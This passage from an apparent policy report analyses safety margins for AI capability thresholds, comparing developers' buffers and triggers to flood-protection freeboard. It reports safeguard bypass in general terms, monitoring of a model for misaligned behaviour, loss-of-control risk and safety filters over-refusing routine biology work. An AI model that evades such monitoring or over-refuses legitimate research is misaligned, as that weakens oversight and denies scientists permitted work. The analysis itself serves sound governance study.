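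Anthropic had the same problem with its upper biological threshold, which covers "significant" help with novel weapons. According to Anterola and colleagues, the company acknowledged in April 2026 that many existing models already gave significant help if the wording was taken at face value. It considered that reading too literal and said it would probably revise the text.

OpenAI places a model at its Critical level for cyberattacks if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal. After preliminary tests, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. Astra's success on Zero Energy doesn't settle the question, because someone who thinks a "hardened" target must have human defenders could accept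 every test result and still place the model below Critical.

A developer can deal with some vague wording by placing the trigger below every reasonable reading. This works for "several months", since three months is a natural minimum. It fails for "significant help", because models have already passed the threshold on the literal reading, so no trigger can come before it. A developer who excludes that reading as unreasonable is redefining the threshold, and so deciding what to prevent. A margin below an undefined threshold provides no known amount of protection. The BFE doesn't have this problem, because "a 1% chance in any year" means the same thing to every engineer, even if some estimate it badly.

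### Deriving a threshold from expected harm

Anterola and colleagues try to replace vague wording with a number by working backward from harm. For each kind of attack, they calculate

expected yearly harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

They then compare the total with and without AI. A threshold would be the level of ability at which the added harm exceeds a limit society has chosen. The result also depends on who can use the model, so they multiply by a factor that is 1 for open public access and lower for restricted access.

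For ransomware attacks on large companies, they assume 50,000 attempts a year and suppose that AI adds 10%, or 5,000 more. They take a 60% chance of success from the 6 attempts in 10 in which Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones. At $4 million per success, the added harm is

5,000 × 0.60 × $4 million = $12 billion a year

Ten kinds of attack add up to $67.9 billion a year for a model of that ability with public access. To bring the total below $1 billion, safeguards would have to cut misuse to about 1.5% of its level under public access.

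The total depends heavily on inputs that nobody has measured. When Anterola and colleagues instead multiply the estimated chances of success at each stage of such an attack, they get 8.4% rather than 60%, which would reduce the $12 billion to $1.7 billion. They don't account for defenders who use AI. The effect of safeguards is also a guess, because there are no public measurements of how often people get past identity checks, bypass filters or steal accounts. The baseline assumes $500 billion in yearly cybercrime, but the true figure could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

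The $1 billion limit also fits the total poorly. Anterola and colleagues take it from laws about a single catastrophe, but 73% of their total comes from phishing, email fraud and other common crimes. A model could add many billions of dollars in small frauds without making any catastrophe more likely.

The threshold is even harder to locate in biology, where there are almost no attacks to count. The researchers found no biological test that covers the whole course of an attack, leaves room for stronger models to score higher, and has been checked by outsiders.

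Their proposed trigger for cyberattacks avoids the harm calculation. A developer would have to strengthen its safeguards once a model completes The Last Ones at a rate distinguishable from zero, with a fixed budget of 100 million tokens. They require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero so that one lucky run can't set off the trigger. But with the type of interval they chose, a single success in ten runs puts the lower end at 0.25%, which is enough to set it off. The test can also miss a capable model, since one that succeeds 10% of the time will fail ten runs in a row about 35% of the time.

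The proposal is still far more exact than "many hardened systems", and an outside auditor could check it. But an exact test score does not establish an exact level of danger, because completing a simulated attack on a weakly defended network shows only that a model has gained an ability. The developer must still judge how much harm that ability could do.

### Which doubts can have probabilities

Elicitation is the easiest of the five to describe with probabilities. Testers can run many models at several budgets and record how far the scores rise, much as engineers use gauge records to estimate the error in a base flood elevation. This range would cover only techniques already tried, and it should be wider for a new model than for those already tested.

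Developers can also use past releases to estimate the size of the next jump, although the record is short and the pace has changed within it. A developer who had relied on the 8-month doubling time would have been badly wrong within months. Developers can also measure how much ability varies among models with the same effective compute, and use that spread to estimate the uncertainty for the next model built in the same way. They have no such data for methods not yet invented.

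The ability needed to cause harm depends on the field. Crime records and tests against defended networks could eventually support probabilities for the cyberattack threshold that most parties would accept. For biological weapons, experts can state probabilities, but there are no attacks to check them against, and two careful experts could disagree by a factor of ten without either having to change their estimate. Under such deep uncertainty, a developer would do better to test its safety margin against several assumed thresholds than to average them.

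A developer can't assign a probability to the meaning of a vague phrase like "several months", because there is no fact about whether it means three or six. The developer could estimate how a regulator would read the phrase, but it would be simpler for OpenAI to write down a number.

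## The margins AI companies and regulators have set

Anthropic and Google DeepMind each published a numerical safety margin and later withdrew the number. Companies now rely mostly on rules for handling uncertainty and on waiting periods. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice must keep a margin, but the code doesn't set its size.

### Buffers measured in effective compute

Anthropic set its margin in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own safeguards. Claude 2, then the company's latest model, was at ASL-2. A model would need ASL-3 safeguards if access to it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks testing for early signs of self-replication. Anthropic promised to pause training before a model became too capable for the security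 measures protecting its weights.

Serious tests take time, so Anthropic could not monitor a model's abilities continuously. It planned to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools. It also designed its tests to trigger at a lower level of ability than the one it was worried about, and aimed for a sixfold "safety buffer".

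Most of that buffer can disappear between two tests. Suppose the threshold is at 600 units of effective compute, so that a sixfold buffer puts the trigger at 100. A model tested at 99 units does not set off the trigger. The next test comes after a fourfold increase, at 396 units, and the threshold is then only 1.5 times as far up the scale. In general, the margin left in the worst case is the buffer divided by the interval between tests:

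6 ÷ 4 = 1.5

The worst case is unlikely, since a test could fall anywhere between 100 and 400 units. A typical test would fall at about 200, which leaves a threefold margin.

That remainder has to cover every other error, including poor elicitation. In the 2023 survey by Davidson and colleagues, most techniques for getting more out of a model improved it more than a fivefold increase in training compute would. If Anthropic's testers had missed a technique equivalent to exactly a fivefold increase, a model that seemed to be at 100 units would have had the ability of one at 500. That error would have used up almost the whole buffer even with continuous testing. With a fourfold gap between tests as well, the model could have reached the equivalent of 1,980 units, more than three times the threshold, before testers caught it.

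Anthropic had also set aside some of the buffer so that training could continue safely during the tests. In the worst case, a run that grew by half during testing would use up the last factor of 1.5.

The policy also made the sixfold buffer a cap as well as a target. If a test triggered before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would stop training and investigate. If it found that the test's buffer was more than sixfold and that the model was not close to dangerous, it would write new tests and resume training. Flood rules set only a minimum, so a house in a town that requires two feet of freeboard can have four.

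Google DeepMind published a similar margin in May 2024, in the first version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*. The framework defined Critical Capability Levels, at which a model may pose heightened risk unless the company takes protective measures. Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. In a footnote, it set the buffer at the same size, sixfold or three months of fine-tuning. The table compares the two plans, with the threshold at 600 units in both.

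| | Anthropic, 2023 | Google DeepMind, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Buffer | 6x | 6x |
| Increase between tests | 4x | 6x |
| Last test that misses the trigger | 99 units | 99 units |
| Next test | 396 units | 594 units |
| Margin left at that test | 1.5x | about 1x, or none |

Google DeepMind's buffer covered only the gap between tests. FEMA's recommended foot of freeboard has the same weakness, because the rise in water level that planners allow from new building can use up the whole foot and leave no margin for anything else.

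Both companies also relied on cautious tests, so these figures understate the margins if the tests worked as intended. Anthropic intended its tests as conservative "warning signs". Google DeepMind planned to use tests that it was confident a model would pass while still more than a sixfold increase away from the critical level. If a model passed them at a twelfth of that level, the worst case, a further sixfold increase, would still leave a margin of a factor of two. But neither company put a number on this extra caution, so nobody could count on it.

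The simplest remedy would have been to test more often. Testing after every doubling, with the same sixfold buffer, would leave at least a threefold margin. Anthropic suggested in 2023 that higher safety levels might need tests that frequent or a larger buffer.

### Why the numbers disappeared

A year later, in October 2024, Anthropic reviewed how well it had followed its policy and admitted that its tests in one domain were "not explicitly designed" to establish the sixfold buffer. Its techniques could not predict a buffer with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. The company thought the risk was minimal because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but it added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

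The margin is hard to apply because it is set in effective compute, while the tests measure ability. To build a test that a model passes at exactly a sixth of the dangerous level, a developer must know what ability is dangerous and how quickly performance on that test rises with effective compute. Anthropic's 2023 definition tracked effective compute through general measures, such as how well a model predicts text. Those measures improve fairly predictably, but they don't show how much more training a model needs before it can help someone make a weapon. An inspector who checks freeboard doesn't have to convert between units, because the floor and the BFE are both heights.

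Anthropic's review also found that some tests had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The company believed the effect was probably small. Still, the leftover margin had to cover errors like these, and Anthropic could not say how large that margin was.

Anthropic's revised policy dropped the sixfold figure. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company now had to make an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from a threshold, including informal estimates of how further training and research would improve the model. A precise buffer remained "an aspirational goal", but Anthropic considered the science of testing too immature to support one. It kept the fourfold testing interval for effective compute, but extended the interval for fine-tuning gains from three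 months to six because teams had rushed their tests to meet the shorter deadline.

Dropping the figure was more honest than keeping one that the tests could not support. But a company that tests at every fourfold increase still needs a buffer of at least fourfold to avoid passing the threshold between tests, and outsiders could no longer see whether Anthropic was aiming for even that much.

Google DeepMind also removed its numbers. Later versions of its framework use an "alert threshold", a test result indicating that a model may reach a critical level before the next round of tests. The safety margin is the distance between the alert threshold and the critical level, but the company no longer states that distance. In April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels, which mark less severe capabilities than the critical levels do. These lower levels give earlier notice, much as a flood gauge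 can have a warning mark below the level at which streets flood. The amount of extra notice depends on how fast models move from one level to the next.

### Acting when danger cannot be ruled out

In May 2025, Anthropic used its stronger ASL-3 safeguards for the first time, on its new model Claude Opus 4. It called this a precaution and had not concluded that the model needed them. Anthropic had ruled out that earlier models would significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, but it could no longer rule this out for the new model.

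The decision included a margin based on uncertainty about the model's ability rather than on compute. If tests place a model's ability within a range, a developer that waits for proof will act only when the bottom of the range reaches the threshold, and one that follows its best estimate will act when the middle does. Anthropic acted when the top of the range reached it. The margin is the distance from the middle to the top, so it shrinks as the tests improve. A similar flood rule would set floors at the upper confidence limit of the flood estimate. On the Swannanoa River at Biltmore, that would add 4.65 feet, while a site with better evidence would need much less.

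OpenAI has adopted the same approach. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published in May to show how the company's practices fit new laws, gives only one example of a safety margin. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence that they had. It also treats the result of any one round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do.

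This rule can work even when a threshold is vaguely worded. Doubt about what counts as a "hardened" target is enough for OpenAI to strengthen Astra's safeguards against cyberattacks.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which remains the basis of the company's approach to severe risks, a model that reaches the High level needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, added safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a model is safe, and a review before a model moves from research to staff use and then to release. A safety case is a natural place to state how far a model is from a threshold and why that distance is enough.

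The rule applies to existing models, so it allows for uncertainty about what the current model can do but not about how much more capable the next one will be. The companies also don't say how confident they must be to rule out a dangerous capability. For a levee, raising confidence of containing the base flood from 90% to 95% can require most of an extra foot of height. Without a stated confidence level, the same evidence can justify either height, and a developer under commercial pressure has reason to settle for less certainty.

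When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it concluded that the model had not reached Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It had therefore already promised to publish a sabotage risk report for every new model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold. The report is a safeguard that Anthropic applies early, and it is less burdensome than holding a model back.

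### What remains in Anthropic's policy

Later that month, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the original had committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

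Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will not commit to following the industry-wide recommendations if its rivals don't. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could become less safe.

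This matters for safety margins because a trigger is only useful if it makes the developer act. A town could require five feet of freeboard and still get flooded houses if owners could ignore the rule whenever the next town ignored it. But Anthropic has kept some firm obligations. It will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections against weapons misuse. If it has clear evidence that it is ahead of every competitor with a highly capable model, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. It has also promised to match or exceed its competitors' safety measures if all of them can make such an argument.

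The latest version, 3.4, took effect in July 2026 and contains no buffer of a stated size. Anthropic suggests that it might be sensible to have earlier or more easily measured thresholds for automated research, with less demanding safeguards, but it has not set any. It publishes risk reports on its models every three to six months, rather than on a fixed schedule measured in effective compute. It adds a separate analysis when it deploys a model significantly more capable than those it has already analyzed.

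Anthropic has also moved its thresholds. In February, its upper biological threshold covered models that could significantly help teams such as those with expert backing and moderate resources. In May, the company raised the ability required, so a model must now be able to replace one of the few hundred world-leading specialists whom such a project would otherwise have to recruit. It also lowered the harm required, from catastrophes "far beyond" COVID-19 to ones comparable to it or worse. The new wording is clearer, and many existing models already met the old wording if it was taken literally. But a model that gives a weapons team a lot of help without being able to replace a specialist met the old wording and does not meet the new one. Raising a threshold increases the margin on paper for every model below it without making any of them safer.

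The threshold for automated AI research has changed even more often. In February, a model would cross it if it could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. In April, Anthropic clarified that this meant progress in AI's overall abilities, not in researchers' productivity. Since July, it has compared the pace of progress with the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest rate it had seen over at least three generations of models without such help. It doesn't count cases where AI only makes up for a slowdown from other causes. Anthropic admits that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

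The July version does create a margin by counting the threshold as met if Anthropic either observes or expects a doubling in the rate of progress. Automation must plausibly be responsible for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further. The company can therefore act on a forecast before any model has reached the level, as it did in November 2026. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Anthropic told US securities regulators that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models". A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

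Unlike the rule about doubt, a forecast allows for the next jump in capability, but it gives early warning only if the forecaster notices the signs in time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's assessment with access to private company data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If they had, Anthropic's November decision came almost four months late, even though it was based on a forecast of what future models would do.

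### Margins measured in time

Anthropic has recently begun to use delay as a margin. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, argues that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable but that developers should slow down enough to proceed safely. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its model weights and improve its alignment work. No security incident prompted the delay. The company will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research on making later models more capable.

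Anthropic's policy gives an example of normal progress in which effective compute grows ninefold in a year. At that pace, it grows by about 9% in the 14-day period and 29% in the six-week period. Both increases are smaller than the 50% growth (a factor of 1.5) that the 2023 buffer left room for in its worst case.

The comparison is somewhat unfair because the delays have a different purpose. A buffer in effective compute allows for uncertainty about where the threshold is, while a delay gives people time to finish the safeguards. Six weeks may be plenty if the only thing missing is a security upgrade that takes five, but it does little if the company has misjudged the threshold by a factor of three. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", since the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. That is a fair description of how far a delay would set Anthropic back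 against its competitors, but it doesn't show how much protection the delay provides.

Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures can keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The pause protects against misuse by the public, but not against theft of the weights or harm a model causes while staff are using it inside the company.

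An auditor could easily confirm a 14-day delay from a company's training records, but confirming a sixfold buffer would require a theory of how AI abilities grow.

### A duty without a size

Developers that sign the voluntary European code of practice must define levels of risk for their models and include a safety margin when they decide whether the risk is acceptable (Safety & Security Chapter, Measure 4.1). The margin must allow for later gains in capability, weak assessments and safeguards that fail.

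That is more than either sixfold buffer covered, since those buffers did not account for the chance that the safeguards would fail once they were on. The code also has developers consider whether similar assessments were inaccurate in the past, which they can measure. A company could record each time later tests showed a model to be more capable than the company had first concluded, and by how much. After a few years, the record would support a margin, as gauge data support an error range for a base flood elevation.

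But the code gives no size or unit for the margin, so auditors have no standard to check a developer's margin against. The drafters had good reason not to fix a number, since the evidence changes so fast, but they could still have required each developer to state and defend its own margin.

OpenAI's governance framework, published partly as the public summary of the safety framework that the code requires, shows how one signatory reads the clause. In it, OpenAI promises "appropriate safety margins" when it decides whether to accept a risk and whether to approve a model for use, but doesn't give their size in either place. The example about threshold crossings that the company can't rule out allows for weak assessments. Treating elicitation results as a lower bound does too, and it also allows for some later gains in capability. OpenAI describes monitoring and other checks on its safeguards,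 but no allowance for how often the safeguards might fail. The full version may contain more, and regulators are better placed than the public to find out.

The framework also suggests that OpenAI did not calculate its thresholds from the harm it wants to prevent. It uses the legal definition of severe harm, which sets the limit on damage at no more than a hundredth of the one in the Preparedness Framework, yet both documents describe the top level for cyberattacks in almost the same words. Any model that can attack many hardened systems may be able to do either amount of damage. In that case, the lower limit on harm probably calls for a lower capability threshold too, which OpenAI has not added.

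### Halfway to expert level

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, have proposed setting thresholds around halfway to expert level, a margin that an outsider could check. In this report's terms, expert ability is the base-case estimate of the dangerous level, and the halfway point is the trigger. The proposal doesn't use effective compute, since a developer needs only a test and a group of experts who have taken it.

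The size of this margin depends heavily on what the test counts. The Last Ones, the simulated 32-step attack on a company network, is an example if completing the whole attack represents expert level. If the test counts steps, halfway is 16, which Claude Opus 4.6 averaged in February 2026. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, so a trigger at 16 steps would have given two months' warning. If the test counts the share of attempts that succeed, halfway is 50%. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in only 3 of its 10 attempts that month, so a trigger at 50% would not have gone off until a later version succeeded in 6 of 10.

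The same problem arises with long attacks. In a 32-step attack, a model that succeeds at each step about 97% of the time is about half as likely to complete the attack as an expert who succeeds 99% of the time. A model halfway to the expert's overall success rate is therefore only about two percentage points behind on each step, and a small improvement in training could close that gap.

The problem in biology is that models have already passed the halfway mark. Experts score about 22% on the Virology Capabilities Test, so the halfway point between zero and the expert score is 11%. Claude Opus 4 scored about 35% in May 2025. A developer using this trigger would have switched on its stronger safeguards before that model, earlier than Anthropic did. Whether that would have been too early depends on how much high scores on such tests translate into help with a real weapon. The laboratory trial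 by Hong and colleagues suggests that in mid-2025 they did not translate into much. In that case the proposal would have erred on the side of caution, and the safeguards would have blocked requests from legitimate biologists for some months.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, objects to the whole approach. It argues that the companies' frameworks, with their numbered levels and triggers, imply too much confidence that a developer knows roughly where the danger begins and will notice before reaching it.

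The history of the sixfold buffer supports the criticism. Anthropic published a precise figure, and a year later conceded that its techniques could not establish one. The criticism applies less to the company's current policy, in which Anthropic acknowledges that it can't yet specify which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold. But acknowledging the uncertainty does not reduce it, and the company has continued to train more capable models. MIRI proposes that governments halt the development of more powerful systems. A halt is justified if the threshold could be almost anywhere above today's models, because then no margin a developer could practically keep would be wide enough. It is harder to defend when developers can estimate even a rough range for the threshold, as test results are beginning to let them do for cyberattacks.

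## A worked choice of margin for a developer

A developer that has a rough range for a dangerous-capability threshold must still decide where in that range to put its trigger. An example with invented numbers can show how a fixed margin, a margin calculated from probabilities and a robust margin differ. Nobody has measured the losses from switching safeguards on too early or too late, so a real developer would have to supply its own figures.

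### The costs of being early and late

The example measures all distances in orders of magnitude of effective compute. A margin of 1 puts the trigger 10x below the base-case estimate, and a margin of 2 puts it 100x below. The two mistakes have different costs:

- **Too early:** 1 unit for each order of magnitude by which the trigger lies below the true threshold.
- **Too late:** 20 units for each order of magnitude by which the trigger lies above the true threshold.

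If effective compute grows ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's example of normal progress, it takes about a year to grow by one order of magnitude. One unit is then roughly the burden of running the stronger safeguards for a year before a model needs them. A year without them after the model crosses the threshold is 20 times as bad.

### A fixed sixfold margin

A developer that wants a fixed rule could use the sixfold buffer (0.78 orders of magnitude) that Anthropic and Google DeepMind once published. Whether that is enough depends on how far off the base-case estimate could be.

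Suppose the true threshold follows a normal distribution centered on the estimate, with standard deviation σ in orders of magnitude. Two-thirds of the time, the estimate is within a factor of about three of the truth if σ is 0.5, and within a factor of ten if σ is 1. The table gives the chance that the trigger comes too late.

| Margin | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sixfold | 6% | 22% |
| 1.5x, the worst case after a fourfold gap between tests | 36% | 43% |

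With no margin at all, the chance would be 50%.

### A margin set by the chance of being late

The probability rule looks for the margin with the lowest expected cost. Let *p* be the chance that the trigger is too late, and suppose the developer lowers the trigger by a small step. If the trigger was too late, the step saves 20 units per order of magnitude. If it was already early enough, the step wastes 1. Lowering the trigger is worthwhile as long as 20*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, so the best margin is where

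20*p* = 1 − *p*, which gives *p* = 1/(1 + 20), or about 4.8%

In a normal distribution, 4.8% of the probability lies more than 1.67 standard deviations below the center. The margin is therefore 1.67σ, which is about 7x when σ is 0.5 and 47x when σ is 1.

Economists call this calculation the newsvendor problem, in which a seller must choose how much to stock before knowing the demand. Under the formula in *Survey of Data-driven Newsvendor* (2024), a seller who loses 20 on each missed sale and 1 on each unsold newspaper should stock enough to meet demand 20 times out of 21. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) applies the same result to people who pay for protection against an uncertain event, such as bad weather. The 4.8% holds for any smooth distribution, but its conversion into 1.67σ depends on the distribution being a bell curve.

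When the uncertainty σ is 0.5, the sixfold margin is nearly optimal, with an expected loss of 1.05 units compared with 1.04 for the best possible margin. When σ is 1, its expected loss is 3.4 units, compared with 2.1 for the best margin. If σ were only 0.2, a margin of about twofold would be enough.

The developer has to choose σ without any record of past thresholds. At ninefold growth a year, a developer that persuaded its reviewers to accept a σ of 0.5 instead of 1 could switch on its safeguards about ten months later, even if its models and costs stayed the same.

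### A margin set by a range

A developer that doesn't trust any probability distribution for the threshold can use a robust rule. Suppose it assumes only that the threshold lies between 2 orders of magnitude below the base-case estimate and 1 above it. Under minimax regret, it then chooses the margin whose largest regret is smallest. A developer that knew the threshold would put the trigger exactly there and incur no cost, so a margin's regret at each possible threshold equals its cost there.

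| Margin | Threshold 1 above | At the estimate | 1 below | 2 below | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| 0.78 (6x) | 1.8 | 0.8 | 4.4 | 24.4 | 24.4 |
| 1.5 (32x) | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 10 | 10 |
| 2.5 (316x) | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 |

Of these four margins, 2.5 has the smallest maximum regret, but it is wider than necessary because the threshold can't be more than 2 below. The best margin, *m*, makes the regret equal at the two ends of the range. If the threshold is 1 above the estimate, the safeguards are early by *m* + 1. If it is 2 below, they are late by 2 − *m*. Setting the costs equal gives

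*m* + 1 = 20(2 − *m*), so *m* = (20 × 2 − 1)/21 = 1.86

That is a margin of about 72x, with a largest regret of 2.86 units.

Perakis and Roels (2008), in *Regret in the Newsvendor Model with Partial Information*, also applied minimax regret to the newsvendor problem, for sellers who know only part of the distribution of demand. Chen and Xie (2020), in *Regret in the Newsvendor Model with Demand and Yield Randomness*, explain that minimax regret is appealing because it avoids the extremes of planning only for the worst case or only for the best. In this example, it gives a margin close to the 100x that a developer would choose if it planned only for the lowest threshold.

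The margin depends heavily on the lower end of the range. If the developer can rule out only thresholds more than 3 orders of magnitude below the estimate, the margin becomes (20 × 3 − 1)/21 = 2.81 orders of magnitude, or about 645x. The upper end has little effect, since raising it from 1 to 2 orders of magnitude above the estimate reduces the margin only from 72x to about 64x. People who want a later trigger will therefore argue about the lowest plausible threshold, which is the hardest part of the range to find evidence about.

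The robust rule puts the trigger 20/21 of the way down the range, exactly where the probability rule would put it if every point in the range were equally likely. A critic could add that the robust rule therefore implicitly assumes a uniform distribution, but the developer can use it without believing that every point is equally likely. Colleagues who disagree about the odds can use the rule as long as they agree on the ends of the range.

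### When the rules agree

The choice between a 47x and a 645x margin may not affect what the developer does next. Suppose its newest model is 10x below the base-case estimate. With any margin larger than 10x, the model has already passed the trigger, so the developer would switch the safeguards on now whether the margin was 47x, 72x or 645x. At ninefold growth a year, the sixfold rule would let the developer wait another 12 weeks, and the probability rule with a σ of 0.5 would let it wait 9.

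The developer's staff therefore don't need to agree on σ. The margin is more than 10x under the probability rule whenever σ is above 0.6, and under the robust rule if nobody can rule out a threshold about 13x below the estimate. Anyone who accepts either condition, and the 20-to-1 cost ratio, should act now.

### Testing the cost of being late

The 20-to-1 ratio is a value judgment. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes the choice as a trade-off between false negatives, where a developer wrongly treats a risk as acceptable, and false positives, where it wrongly treats one as too high. The paper recommends a larger margin of safety when the harm is more serious and harder to reverse, and argues that regulators have more legitimacy than companies to decide how much risk is acceptable. The table shows how the margin changes with the ratio, using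 the original range for the robust rule.

| Cost of being late, relative to early | Probability rule, σ = 0.5 | Probability rule, σ = 1 | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3x | 9x | 32x |
| 20 | 7x | 47x | 72x |
| 100 | 15x | 214x | 93x |
| 1,000 | 35x | 1,230x | 99x |

The robust margin can't exceed 100x because the rule assumes that the threshold is no lower than a 100x margin would cover. At high ratios and a σ of 1, it is therefore much less cautious than the probability rule, even though people usually think of robust methods as the careful choice.

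Some regulators are more averse to large accidents than a simple count of deaths would imply. Koessler and colleagues cite the Dutch nuclear standard, which requires an accident with ten times as many deaths to be a hundred times less likely. If a developer discovered that the harm from its model could be ten times worse than it had assumed, the ratio would rise from 20 to 200 under a simple count and to 2,000 under the Dutch standard. With a σ of 1, the margin would be about 380x under the simple count and 1,950x under the Dutch standard.

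The example also assumes that the loss grows steadily with the delay. That assumption doesn't fit the theft of a model's weights, which the developer can't get back however quickly it then improves its security. Suppose instead that being late causes a loss of 20 units, however long the delay. The probability rule then gives about 15x when σ is 0.5 and 112x when σ is 1. These margins are roughly twice the earlier ones because being slightly late now causes the full loss rather than a small fraction of it. The robust rule gives exactly 100x, since any smaller margin allows a regret of 20.

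A loss without limit is harder to handle, because the expected loss can be infinite whatever margin the developer chooses. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the threshold lies below the estimate, a 10% chance that it is more than 1 order of magnitude below and a 2% chance that it is more than 2 below, with the chance continuing to fall fivefold at each step. Suppose also that being slightly late causes a loss of 2 units, and that the loss grows tenfold with each order of magnitude of delay. Each further step down then adds twice as much expected loss as the one before, so the total is infinite.

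Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, found the same problem in economic models of severe warming. Too few extreme events have occurred to show how quickly their probability falls as they get worse, so the expected loss can be infinite unless the analyst sets a maximum loss. The answer then depends on that maximum. In the developer's case, a maximum loss of 200 units gives a margin of about 63x, 2,000 units gives 193x and 20,000 units gives 550x.

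Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, calls this situation "strong tail dominance". He compares it to a rule for how far to build from an earthquake fault, where the safe distance keeps growing as planners consider rarer earthquakes. But he argues that it requires very strong assumptions. A society that treated the loss as unlimited would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance of a collision, and real societies don't do this. He adds that a disaster no policy can prevent shouldn't influence the choice of policy. If the developer's safeguards would fail in the worst case anyway, that case is no reason to switch them on earlier.

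The robust rule gives a margin of about 70x even when the loss grows tenfold at each step, almost the same as before. This stability depends entirely on the assumption that the threshold is no more than 2 orders of magnitude below the estimate. A developer that isn't sure of that assumption still has to deal with the tail when it chooses the range.

### What early safeguards cost in practice

The ratio also depends on how much a developer loses by acting early, for which there is more evidence. Filtering ordinary traffic now takes little extra computing. According to *Exstill* (2026), Anthropic's early classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers, added 23.7% to the computing needed to run a model and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a later system that added 3.5%, refused one query in 2,000, and resisted attacks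 better than the others in the comparison. Other safeguards still take more computing. OpenAI monitors Astra for misaligned behavior whenever customers have it use tools, and *Exstill* notes that the company describes the computing cost as significant.

The average refusal rate is a poor measure of the burden on biologists, who are the people most affected by safeguards against biological weapons. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 combinations of model and software on 61 routine tasks adapted from published research. Their refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74%. Most refusals came from the providers' filters, before the model had processed the task. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of the tasks, and the model itself refused only another 4%.

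Wintermute and colleagues chose tasks that sound risky, such as designing proteins that bind to cobra venom, so models would probably refuse ordinary biology tasks less often. They don't claim that an ideal system would accept every task. Still, journals had published work of this kind, and a filter that blocks 40% of it significantly hinders research. Developers often advertise lower rates of false refusal, but *RefusalBench* (2026) found no shared evidence for such claims about scientific work.

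Anthropic accepted a large drawback of this kind when it launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked and passed to a less capable model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, August 2026) reports that a better classifier reduced these diversions by about 85%. The classifier still blocks some content that is very likely harmless, which Anthropic calls a "safety margin", and requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design are still diverted.

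The broad filter let everyone else use the model immediately. According to Anthropic, waiting for a better filter would have delayed general access by weeks or months. Releasing the model with the broad filter was a reasonable tradeoff if most customers had no need for biology, but the burden fell mainly on the researchers who could have done the most good with the model.

Delay is usually the most expensive safeguard, though its cost is hard to isolate. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Anthropic was withholding Claude Mythos from general release while it worked on safeguards. The company had promised to cover the first $100 million in costs for participants in Glasswing, its limited-access program. But one skeptic in the article suspected that Anthropic lacked the computing capacity to serve the model widely. If so, some of the delay would have happened even without safety concerns.

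Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, modeled a longer delay, in which an AI lab first devotes its computing to safety research and then resumes development. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services, including everything they would have received in the first two years. The chance of an irreversible loss of human control falls from 75% to 8%. Gan does not put the lost services and the reduced risk on a common scale, but on these figures the policy is worthwhile for anyone who thinks the catastrophe would be at least a fifth as bad as losing all five years of services.

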